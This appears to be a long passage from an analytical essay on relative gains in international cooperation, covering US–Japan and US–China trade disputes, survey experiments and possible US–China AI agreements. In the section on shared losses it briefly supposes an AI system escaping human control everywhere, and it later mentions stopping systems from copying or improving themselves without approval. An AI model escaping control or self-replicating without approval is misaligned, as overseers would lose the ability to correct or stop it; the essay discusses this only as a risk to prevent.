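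In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Mastanduno examined three US disputes with Japan from the late 1980s. US officials worried about Japan's relative gains in all three, but this worry did not always determine US policy.

The first dispute was over the FS-X, a fighter aircraft that Japan had wanted to build itself. The United States persuaded Japan to develop a modified version of the American F-16 instead, and they signed an agreement in 1988. Critics in Congress then objected that the project would teach Japan how to build airliners that competed with Boeing's. The new Bush administration reopened the deal, obtained a firm promise that American companies would get about 40 per cent of the production work, and restricted Japan's access to some of the flight-control software. The project went ahead, so concern about relative gains changed the terms of cooperation but did not stop it.

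Satellites provide stronger evidence. Japan was using government orders to build up its satellite industry, and in 1989 the United States named this an unfair practice under Super 301, a trade law that could lead to sanctions. In June 1990, Japan agreed to let foreign companies compete for all its government satellites except research satellites. American manufacturers were well ahead and could expect to win most of the orders, which left Japan's infant industry with little chance of catching up. An American government worried about relative gains would have wanted this outcome.

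Americans who worried about Japan's lead in high-definition television (HDTV) lost the policy argument. Japan had spent years developing a system, and many people in Washington feared that whoever led in television sets would also lead in the chips and displays inside them. According to the Economic Policy Institute (1989), the Defense Department and its research agency were making an effort unprecedented in US history to stop the erosion of American manufacturing in semiconductors and HDTV. Crane warned that choosing the wrong television system could damage both the economy and national security. The Bush administration nevertheless refused the large programme of loans and grants that the electronics industry requested. The fear also turned out to be exaggerated, because American companies soon developed digital systems that made Japan's mainly analogue one obsolete.

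Concern about relative gains can therefore survive without any fear of invasion. But a simpler explanation for the satellite case is that American companies wanted to sell satellites. A government that cared nothing about relative gains (k = 0) would also have demanded access to Japan's market. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, complained that earlier studies of relative gains had failed to separate policies meant to protect a country's security from those meant to make it richer. The restrictions on fighter software are harder to explain commercially, although protecting Boeing's future sales was also an economic aim.

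### China before the AI controls

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The United States had negotiated the terms and, the year before, had agreed to make its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. China's economy was already growing several times as fast as America's, and trade was expected to help it grow further. Washington accepted this while China's nuclear deterrent was weak. As late as 2006, Lieber and Press counted only 18 Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States, all stationary and kept unfueled.

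China then deployed mobile long-range missiles, and in the following decade its missile submarines began to patrol. The United States nonetheless grew more concerned about relative gains. Its national security strategy of December 2017 described China as a competitor trying to displace it in Asia. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs, and Congress tightened the rules on Chinese investment and on exports of emerging technologies. Over the next two years, Washington cut the telecommunications company Huawei off from much of its supply of advanced chips, and in 2022 it imposed the wider controls on AI chips.

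This sequence is the reverse of what we would expect if concern about relative gains falls as mutual vulnerability becomes more secure. But China's new missiles made China safer from the United States without weakening America's own deterrent. That deterrent was not in doubt against China in either period, so Americans had no reason to become more or less afraid of conquest. The build-up did reduce the chance that the United States could destroy most of China's missiles in a war, which limited Washington's freedom to act near Taiwan. A government that valued that freedom might well have grown more anxious about Chinese technology as China's deterrent improved.

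The simplest rival explanation is that China's economy was small in 2001. If, for illustration, it always grew by 8 per cent a year and America's by 2 per cent, China would still have added less output than America that year.

| Year | China's economy as a share of America's | Output added by a year of 8% growth in China | Output added by a year of 2% growth in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
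| 2001 | 13% | $107 billion | $212 billion |
| 2007 | 25% | $284 billion | $289 billion |
| 2017 | 63% | $985 billion | $392 billion |

If these amounts were the two sides' gains from a single deal, a United States with a k of 1 would have valued the deal at $317 billion in 2001 and at minus $201 billion in 2017. Its policy would have reversed without any change in its attitude to gaps. The calculation is crude, since most of this growth would have happened without any agreement, and an official who looked at growth rates would have seen China gaining all along. Still, a country that is far ahead can easily mistake its comfortable position for indifference to relative gains.

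American officials may not have thought they were accepting the smaller gain. China had to cut tariffs and open its markets to join the WTO, while the United States mostly promised to keep the low tariff rates it had been renewing every year. President Clinton called the agreement a one-way street in America's favor. Many in Washington also hoped that trade would make China more liberal and less likely to become an enemy.

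Those hopes faded by the mid-2010s, as China built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea and announced plans to lead in advanced manufacturing. Americans could also object to a large absolute loss. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. Bown and McCulloch (2009) compared American trade conflicts with Japan and China and found that in both, the United States tried to slow imports and increase exports. Since Washington treated an ally and a potential enemy so similarly, much of the conflict with China probably had commercial causes too.

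Even in the years of open trade, the United States held back technology that could improve China's weapons. After American companies helped investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets, Congress in 1998 put commercial satellites under the same export rules as munitions. Chinese factories could still sell Americans an unlimited number of televisions. As with wheat and computers in the Soviet case, US restrictions depended more on what was being sold than on how much China gained.

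### Do states trade less with their rivals?

In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield predicted that governments would generally trade more freely with allies than with adversaries. Trade makes both partners more productive, which frees resources that each can spend on its military. That extra strength is welcome in an ally but dangerous in an adversary. Gowa and Mansfield expected alliances to affect trade more when the world has two dominant powers, because allies then have less opportunity to change sides and use their gains against their former partner.

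They tested the argument on trade between major powers over the 80 years beginning in 1905. They used a statistical model to predict how much each pair of powers would trade, based on factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them, and then checked whether allies traded more than predicted. Allies did, by a large and statistically significant amount, and the effect was stronger when the world had two dominant powers.

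The period with two dominant powers was also the nuclear period. If secure deterrence had freed governments to ignore who was getting richer, alliances should have mattered less for trade after 1945, but they seem to have mattered more. This is some evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons made relative gains unimportant, though the pattern has other plausible explanations. The Soviet Union had a state-run economy that traded little with the West partly by choice, and the United States was helping its allies rebuild.

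Later studies also cast doubt on the finding. James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Tressa Tabares used a similar model for major powers from 1907 to 1990. According to Poliscidata's *Contrasting Theories*, they found that democracies traded more with each other, as did states with similar interests, but that alliances did not have the expected effect. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, tried to explain why such studies disagreed. He found higher trade only among states that had promised to defend each other, and not among those in looser alliances.

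Rivals often trade even when they are fighting. In *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1999), Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy followed seven pairs of states from 1870 onwards and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade. Mariya Grinberg's *Trade in War* (2025) offers a reason. A government at war bans the sale of a product to the enemy only if the enemy could quickly turn it into an advantage on the battlefield and the lost revenue would be too small to seriously damage the government's own long-term strength.

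Advanced chips are hard to place in this scheme. Training an AI system on them may take months, and turning that system into better weapons may take years, which would favor selling. But a government preparing for a war that might come in ten years also has to count gains that are slow to become weapons. Chip companies spend part of their sales revenue on designing the next generation of chips, so the revenue matters to more than their shareholders.

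Liberman's two cases predate nuclear weapons. Britain traded heavily with Germany before the First World War, and the United States traded heavily with Japan before the Second, supplying most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941. He concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in either case. One reason he gave is that when there are several great powers, a state can rarely make itself safer by cutting trade with just one. He also argued that economic conflict can make a rival more dangerous. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States cut off its oil.

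If states with no nuclear deterrent were willing to enrich their likely enemies, then trade between the United States and China is not enough to show that nuclear weapons reduced anyone's fears. Liberman's reasoning may also apply less well to the most advanced AI, where the rivalry is mainly between two countries and cutting off one buyer would shift the balance more.

### Separating deterrence from everything else

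We can't measure how much secure deterrence reduces concern for relative gains, because no pair of rivals has acquired secure deterrents while everything else between them stayed the same. For the United States and the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as the division of Europe and a contest between two economic systems. China's deterrent improved while its economy was catching up and its government was becoming more assertive.

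Comparing different goods within one relationship avoids part of this problem, because the nuclear balance is the same for all of them. The sales of wheat and the bans on computers are good evidence that governments care more about what a rival can convert into military power. But we can't tell from them whether Washington would have been more reluctant to sell wheat if its missiles had been vulnerable.

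Evidence from other nuclear rivals is also inconclusive. India gave Pakistan normal trading terms in 1996, two years before both countries tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan never fully reciprocated, and India withdrew the terms in 2019 after a suicide bombing in Kashmir. India's trade with China grew from about $3 billion in 2000 to about $125 billion in 2021, even though their soldiers had fought a deadly battle on the border in 2020. China sold far more than it bought. India responded to the fighting by banning dozens of Chinese phone apps and restricting Chinese investment, but it kept buying Chinese machinery and electronics. Both rivalries were between nuclear powers, so their nuclear weapons cannot explain why India traded so much with China and so little with Pakistan.

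## Do citizens count a rival's gain as a loss?

Political scientists have used survey experiments to test whether people turn against a profitable trade deal when they learn that the other country would profit more. They randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, they can attribute the difference to the wording. Historical cases can't isolate the effect of a rival's gains in this way, because other things always change at the same time.

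### When China gains more

*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) reports the most direct test, run in August 2018 during the US–China trade war. Yeung and Quek recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and split them into eight groups. Four groups read about China and four about an unnamed "Country X". Some read a proposal to remove limits on imports, which would make citizens of both countries better off. Others read a proposal to impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt the foreigners.

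Half the groups also read an extra sentence. Those considering a proposal to remove limits read that the foreigners would gain significantly more than Americans, and those considering a proposal to impose limits read that the foreigners would lose significantly more than Americans gained. Everyone then rated the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favor).

| Proposal | Partner | Average support without the extra sentence | Average support with it | Change |
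|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both sides gain) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits (both sides gain) | Country X | 4.88 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (only Americans gain) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits (only Americans gain) | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

When people learned that China would gain more, support for removing limits fell by 0.71 points, far more than chance would explain. For Country X, support fell by 0.29 points, which was not significant by the conventional standard because chance alone would produce a fall that large about 8 per cent of the time. Yeung and Quek concluded that people care about relative gains especially when the partner is China. That is likely given their figures, but not certain, because the two falls differ by 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 0.26, and chance would produce a difference of that size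 roughly one time in ten.

Even so, the average respondent did not turn against the deal, since 3.69 is above the midpoint of the scale. In Grieco's formula, the average American seems to have a k above zero but too low to make them refuse it. Individuals disagreed widely, however, and the share who favored the deal with China fell by about 11 percentage points. Average support still fell from 4.71 to 4.13 when Republicans were excluded.

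### When China loses more

Harm to a rival counts as a benefit under Grieco's formula, as in the earlier tariff example. Suppose the United States gains 3 units from an import limit and China loses 3. With k at 0.5, the policy is worth 6 to the United States. If China loses 9 instead, the policy is worth 9.

By contrast, Yeung and Quek's respondents liked import limits less when China would lose more, even in the middle of a trade war. Reading an extra sentence about China's losses raised the share who expressed concern for others in their written explanations by 16 percentage points and lowered the share who gave self-interested reasons by the same amount. Most of those who showed concern wrote that they did not want to harm foreign citizens, and some called the policy unfair. Fear of Chinese retaliation did not become more common.

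No single value of k can describe people like this. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that fits them better, in which people dislike a gap in either direction but dislike it more when they are behind. Suppose Americans subtract half the gap from their own gain when China is ahead and a quarter when the US is ahead. The 3-and-6 chip deal is then worth 1.5 to them. An import limit is also worth 1.5 if China loses 3 from it, and nothing if China loses 9.

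Lifting an export control on AI chips resembles the proposal to remove limits, and adding one resembles the proposal to impose them. The same person might therefore oppose lifting controls because China would gain more, and oppose new ones because Chinese people would lose more. Public opinion would then tend to favor the existing policy. Sympathy for Chinese people would probably be weaker in the case of chips, though, because Yeung and Quek asked about the welfare of ordinary citizens, while a question about chips might mention military laboratories.

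### Which partner, and whose jobs

Yeung and Quek also reviewed three earlier experiments. In *Motivations for Choice* (2002), David Rousseau kept the split of gains fixed and varied the partner country. He asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Respondents were more willing to support it with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

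Russia was the country most able to destroy the United States, and Japan was an ally without nuclear weapons. The answers therefore seem to follow economic rivalry more closely than military danger, much as American policy towards Japan did in the 1980s. But because every respondent read about the same split of the gains, people may have disliked trading with Japan and China on any terms. Rousseau also found that many people did not compare gains consistently. Some wanted equal shares, while others compared gains when both countries were winning but considered only their own country's result when it was losing.

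Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) wrote twelve scenarios that varied how the gains from trade were split and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and rich or poor. A sizeable share of their American respondents reasoned like realists, and were most eager to restrict trade when the United States fell behind a rich enemy. The same result would follow from Powell's argument, since a rich enemy is best able to turn its gains against you.

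The third experiment, in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017), found no average effect. In December 2013, 2,350 Americans read about trade policies. Some read that a policy would create jobs in both countries, and others that it would create jobs in the United States and destroy them abroad. Average support was almost the same, at 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale.

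Those averages combined opposite reactions. Mutz and Kim had earlier measured each person's social dominance orientation, meaning how much they favor hierarchy over equality between groups. People who scored above the median preferred the policy that destroyed foreign jobs, while those who scored below it preferred the policy that helped both countries. The half of Americans who had said beforehand that trade helps one country's employment and hurts the other's also preferred the policy that destroyed foreign jobs. Yeung and Quek suspected that job losses abroad had aroused both rivalry and sympathy, which cancelled out, and their own results make this plausible.

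Mutz and Kim's respondents also thought the United States gained more when the partner lost jobs, although the stated American gain was the same. A similar problem probably affects Yeung and Quek's experiment. Someone who reads that China will gain more may conclude that America will gain less than it should, and so object partly because of America's absolute gains.

### The fear of decline

People may also worry about where a series of deals will lead. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) reports matching experiments run in the United States and China between December 2020 and January 2021. Among respondents told that their country's economy was declining relative to an unnamed trading partner, support for a trade agreement with that partner fell by 43 per cent in the United States and 18 per cent in China. Among Americans told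 that they were declining relative to China, it fell by 86 per cent.

The Americans who read about decline expected their country to benefit less from the international order in the future, and this partly explained their opposition. Their reasoning is close to Powell's idea that a relative loss today can become an absolute loss later, though the later loss need not come from war.

Chinese respondents who read that China was rising relative to the United States also became 28 per cent less willing to sign a trade agreement with the United States. Concern about relative gains can't easily explain this, since they had just read that their own side was gaining. Resentment of American tariffs is a more likely reason. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* reports from three experiments in China that American protectionism reduced Chinese support for trade, and parallel experiments on technology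 cooperation gave the same result. Export controls meant to keep China behind in AI may therefore also make the Chinese public less willing to cooperate on it.

### What polls on AI ask

Pollsters have often asked Americans about racing China in AI but rarely about sharing gains with it. Most people say leading matters when they are asked only that and don't have to consider what they would give up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports this from a nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults.

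Support for staying ahead weakens when survey questions weigh it against safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research survey in which a majority of voters chose stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Results were less clear in a Politico poll reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026). There, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

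In these questions, the United States holds back alone. Under an agreement, China would hold back too, so the relative loss would be smaller and support might be higher. Support might instead be lower if people expected China to cheat.

Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 36 per cent of US adults thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead, 18 per cent thought the two were level, and a third were not sure. If Nguyen and colleagues' results on trade carry over to AI, a belief that China is ahead should make Americans less likely to support an unequal deal.

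General goodwill is more common than these figures suggest. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, support cooperation and engagement with China. Technology seems to be an exception, since a survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, found most Americans skeptical of sharing it with China.

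Evidence from China is thinner. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared opinion on AI regulation in seven countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The preference for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, though a Chinese citizen who trusts Beijing to regulate AI might still welcome a deal with Washington.

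*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes, describes an experiment that tested messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages had little effect, but one about the risks of such a race produced a 27 per cent fall in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Neither this experiment nor any of the polls specified how the gains from an AI agreement would be divided, and no known AI survey has done so.

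### An experiment that would include nuclear deterrence

None of these studies varied nuclear vulnerability either. Yeung and Quek's respondents lived in a country that could retaliate against a Chinese nuclear attack, and they still minded China's larger gain, which is some evidence that deterrence does not remove the concern. But probably few of them were thinking about nuclear deterrence, and nobody knows whether they would have minded more if American missiles had been vulnerable.

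A better experiment would describe one AI agreement and independently vary China's gain and the security of the two deterrents. Every version would state that the United States gains $30 billion, so that nobody could infer a smaller American gain, while China gains $15 billion, $30 billion or $60 billion. Respondents would also read that experts expect both countries, only the United States, only China or neither country to remain able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This design has twelve groups, and the same experiment could run in China with the roles reversed.

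If fear of conquest drives the concern, Americans should mind China's $60 billion gain much less when their own deterrent is secure, and it should matter little whether China's is. If they mind the gain just as much whether or not their own deterrent is secure, they are worried about something else, such as jobs or status. They might also mind it more when China's deterrent is secure, perhaps because they expect a safer China to be bolder over Taiwan.

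The wording would need care, because news that American submarines had become easy to find could also make China sound more hostile. The researchers should therefore ask afterwards what people thought China intended. They would also need many more respondents than Yeung and Quek, who had about 217 in each group. With answers as varied as theirs, a study would need about 1,100 per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that secure deterrence had halved a fall of 0.7 points. The full design would take more than 13,000 people in each country. A version with only two splits, varying only the American deterrent, would take about 4,500.

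### Do leaders have to listen?

Even a perfect experiment on citizens wouldn't show what governments do. Nguyen and colleagues argue that citizens matter because they pay for a trade war through higher prices and slower growth, and that in the United States they can punish politicians at elections. China's leaders don't face such elections, but they did consult the public about how to respond to American tariffs. Nguyen and colleagues accept that particular decisions don't always follow popular opinion.

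Public opinion probably constrains AI policy less than it does trade in cars or steel. Few voters know which chips need an export licence, and an administration can change the rules without a vote in Congress. A treaty, however, needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could promote one by describing what Americans would gain, but opponents would reply that China would gain more. If that argument reduced support by 11 percentage points, as it did in Yeung and Quek's experiment, a narrowly popular treaty could fail. A president who personally cared only about absolute gains might then decide not to propose it.

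Leaders may also be more worried about China than their voters are. In a poll that Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Americans gave more support to AI guardrails and copyright protection than to the idea that leading China in technology is important. A coalition of creative organizations that campaigns on AI commissioned the poll, so the choice of questions may have favored that result. If the result is accurate, an American government that rejected an AI agreement because China would gain more could not blame the decision entirely on its voters.

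## Which AI agreements would benefit both sides without shifting the balance?

Whether China would gain more than the United States from an AI agreement, and whether that would matter, depends on what the two countries agree to do. Opponents can claim that China would gain more from any agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which made neither country stronger. Selling advanced chips to China would make it stronger, and most other proposals fall in between.

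| Agreement | What both sides gain | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | less risk of accidental war | almost none |
| Denying terrorists AI help with biological weapons | fewer attacks and pandemics | small, unless the rules burden one side's companies more |
| Slowing down AI development | more time to make systems safe | depends on the design, but often favors the follower |
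| Sharing safety methods | safer systems | small, unless the methods also make AI more capable |
| Trading chips, models and expertise | revenue and better technology | often large |

### Losses that both countries want to avoid

There are no good estimates of what these agreements would be worth, but two figures give a sense of scale. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion in output by the end of 2024. If an engineered pandemic did similar damage, an agreement that cut its yearly probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save about $14 billion a year on average, not counting deaths. The chipmaker Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that new American rules on exports to China would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. The comparison is rough, because the $8 billion is revenue, most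 of which Nvidia might replace by selling to other countries, and the tenth of a percentage point is invented.

Under Grieco's formula, preventing a loss raises the same relative-gains problem as any other gain. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack by criminals would do 10 units of damage to the United States and 4 to China. Preventing it is then a gain of 10 for one and 4 for the other, and if China's k, or sensitivity to gaps, is above two-thirds, it would rather leave both countries exposed. Powell's account gives a more sensible answer. Preventing the attack leaves the United States no stronger than it already is, so China has nothing new to fear from it. And if the disaster is an AI system that escapes human control everywhere, both countries could lose everything, so there would be no gap between their gains from preventing it.

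Brundage and Werner (2025) make a similar distinction in *America First Meets Safety First*. They argue that the two countries share an interest in human survival, but that their interests diverge over less extreme outcomes, where relative gains and the distribution of power are at stake.

What each side gives up to prevent a loss is often a bigger problem than unequal exposure to it. Suppose that slowing down AI research would spare each country an expected loss of 10 units from accidents. The leader gives up 7 units of commercial and military advantage by slowing down, and the follower gives up only 2. Their net gains are 3 and 8, so a leader with a k above 0.6 refuses, even though both would avoid the same loss. Cooperating to avoid a loss is therefore safe only when both sides give up about the same amount to prevent it, or very little.

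In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thought AI-enabled terrorism might be suitable for such an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union came to see that both were safer if fewer countries had nuclear weapons. Fearon suggested that the United States and China might have a similar interest in containing AI that helps people engineer chemical and biological weapons. States can deter each other from using such weapons, but lone individuals and small groups are harder to deter.

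Fearon also thought that dual use would be a far bigger obstacle with AI than it was with nuclear technology. Very few people need enriched uranium, but many scientists could use an AI system that is good at biology, and governments would struggle to monitor which of them were doing forbidden work. He was even less hopeful about limiting AI-generated propaganda, since governments are among those who want to use it.

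Controls on dangerous biology could also burden the two countries unequally. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. A ban on publishing models with dangerous biological capabilities would disrupt the Chinese companies more, and Beijing might suspect that this was its purpose. Requiring laboratories in both countries to screen orders for synthetic DNA would spread the burden more evenly.

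A mutual slowdown is harder to balance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that if China feared American ASI enough to attack American data centres, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important area.) Delaney adds that the size of the gap in capabilities matters more than which country reaches ASI a week earlier.

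A slowdown's effect on that gap depends on its terms. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries agree to go no further than the level the United States has already reached, China can catch up without breaking the agreement. If each stops where it is, the gap stays the same, but China has to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasts. If both work at half speed, the gap in capabilities stays the same, but China needs twelve months to reach the present American level. A follower can copy or steal the leader's work, so even a slowdown that looks neutral may help China a little.

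### Safety methods that also make AI more capable

Even safety research, which seems like the easiest thing for rivals to share, can make AI systems more useful as well as safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model much better at following instructions. A country that taught its rival the method to improve safety would also improve the rival's products.

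Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for areas where this danger is small. For each area, they asked whether cooperation might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They concluded that researching verification and writing shared protocols were safer than building joint infrastructure or evaluating models together.

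Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Because the rival has already stated the fact, confirming it teaches the inspector little about how to build better AI. But the rival might hide a flaw in a jointly developed verification tool so that it could later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

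Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or an agreed procedure for assessing risks, mostly record what both sides already know, so agreeing on them reveals little. Governments still try to get standards that favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese organizations have pushed through such standards at the International Telecommunication Union, but regard this kind of misuse as the exception.

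Evaluations are riskier to share because testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model to learn whether it could help with a cyberattack. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A country that shared an equally effective trick today would improve its rival's models. Even a good test for a dangerous skill could help a government that wanted to develop that skill track its progress.

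These are untested judgements by researchers who compared the risks but did not estimate the benefits. Some areas may be safe to share only because they contain little of value. The most encouraging precedent combined low risk with a real benefit. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had good locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

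A close equivalent in AI would be a method that reliably stops a system from copying or improving itself without human approval. If the method didn't also make the system more capable, the leading country would have good reason to share it.

Bucknall and colleagues think countries could jointly develop standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while keeping their own defences secret. But the country with better models has more to lose from theft, so good security everywhere would favour it by helping it keep its lead.

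### Chips, models and expertise

Trade can bring larger gains than safety cooperation, and it is more likely to shift the balance. When China buys a chip, nobody else can use that chip at the same time, whereas both countries can use a published method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that outperformed several leading American models with a fraction of the computing power. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American companies, but Brundage and Werner note that he also said Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's efficiencies. DeepSeek had described its methods publicly, so American companies could use them. A more efficient method may even help the country with more chips most, because that country can apply it on a larger scale.

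Researchers also spread benefits to both countries. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. AI developers around the world adopted the design. The laboratory also gave China's young AI industry experience and contacts, and the laboratory's first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. It would be very hard to say which country gained more from the laboratory.

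A government that worries about relative gains has a stronger case for restricting chips than for restricting published research, and chips are also much easier to keep out of China than ideas are.

### Getting powerful AI at the same time

If sharing parts of AI can upset the balance, the two countries could instead build the most advanced AI together. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two governments would share control and profits equally. If this laboratory stayed ahead of every other, both countries would get the most powerful AI at about the same time. Neither would have a temporary advantage to exploit, or a reason to attack before the other pulled further ahead.

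In one analogy, the AI race is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to call the race off, they should. But a runner who starts at mile 9.5 while the opponent starts at mile zero has good reason to run.

Suppose the shared laboratory is worth 0 to each country, winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth −100. Suppose also that racing causes accidents and wasted effort that lower each country's result by 20, whoever wins. If the two countries are equally likely to win, racing is worth −20 to each on average, so both should cooperate. A country does better by racing only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent.

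The strongest objection is that one of the two countries may be far enough ahead to prefer racing. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 40 by racing, and a joint laboratory would shift the balance of power against it by giving away its lead. Goldstein and Salib concede that a country far ahead may be right to race, so their proposal appeals least to the government with the most to contribute. Equal access to the same model would also leave power unequal, because the country with more data centres could run more copies and the country with more factories could build more of what the model designed.

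The strength of the objection depends on the size of the lead. When Goldstein and Salib wrote, the best Chinese model seemed to be a generation behind the best American one. A month later, Brundage and Werner wrote that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones some months after the American systems were released, and that the gap had narrowed. A gap that small gives the case against racing some force, although American companies also have stronger unreleased models.

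A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. Goldstein and Salib discuss races with this kind of momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. They argue that level competitors have little reason to race, because the first step ahead is worth the least. But that step also brings the later, more valuable ones within reach, which could be a reason to race hard from the start.

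Secure nuclear deterrence helps Goldstein and Salib's case. In their article on deterrence, they concluded that if nuclear deterrence survives, a United States that lost the AI race would lose much of its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. In the footrace analogy, the loser is no longer shot, and the winner's prize is smaller. If winning adds 25 and losing subtracts 25, instead of 100 each, and racing still subtracts 20 either way, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. Both countries may still race if each overestimates its own chances.

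### Evening out an unequal deal

Putting the same limit on both sides is the simplest way to balance an agreement, but it can affect them very differently. Suppose that without an agreement the United States would train its models with 10 units of computing power and China with 4. A ceiling of 5 would halve US use and leave China's unchanged. If both cut their use by half, the United States would have 5 and China 2, which preserves the ratio but keeps China behind. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble negotiating the 1972 limits on missiles. As Fearon recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, much of the difficulty was over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

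Reciprocal steps reduce the risk that one side takes its benefits and then leaves the agreement. Washington might license one batch of chips after Beijing opens a data centre to inspectors, and another after the inspectors report. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggested that countries could make access to new chips or large cloud services depend on meeting agreed safety standards, and might remotely switch off the hardware of a confirmed violator. But few governments would want to rely on chips that a rival could switch off.

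A side payment changes the split directly. Suppose an agreement gives the leader 5 and the follower 8. If the follower pays the leader 1.5, each ends up with 6.5 and there is no gap left. The leader may accept much less than that, depending on its k:

| Leader's k | Value of the deal to the leader without a payment | Smallest payment that stops it refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 |
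| 5 | −10 | 0.91 |
| so high that it accepts no gap | always negative | 1.5 |

The compensation could be cash, a share of profits, guaranteed supplies of minerals or a concession in an unrelated dispute. Keohane thought that international institutions make such exchanges easier to arrange because they bring many issues together.

In a real negotiation, nobody would know that the gains were 5 and 8. The follower would have reason to claim that it gained only 6, in which case a payment of 0.5 would seem to equalize the gains. The leader would have reason to understate its own gain too.

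A payment that equalises the gains may also leave power unequal. The follower might get its 8 units mainly as computing power, while the leader gets much of its share as money. If the follower later uses its computing power to extract concessions, the leader still benefits from the even split as long as it gives up less than 6.5 units. If the leader would have to give up more than 13, the whole joint gain, no split could make the deal worthwhile for it.

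### Hard bargaining over a lasting deal

Two countries that both want a deal may still hold out for better terms, even if both have secure nuclear deterrents. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states bargain over which of two agreements to adopt and then have to enforce it. Each prefers a different agreement, and both suffer while they hold out.

When neither side gives way at once, the expected delay in the model is

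D / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D))

Here the joint gain from an agreement is 1 unit a year, D is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred terms than from the other state's, c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Suppose each state would get 0.6 a year under its preferred agreement and 0.4 under the other, so D is 0.2, and each loses 0.1 a year without an agreement. If they discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the expected delay is two years. If a secure peace makes them more patient, so that they discount by only 5 per cent, the expected delay is four years.

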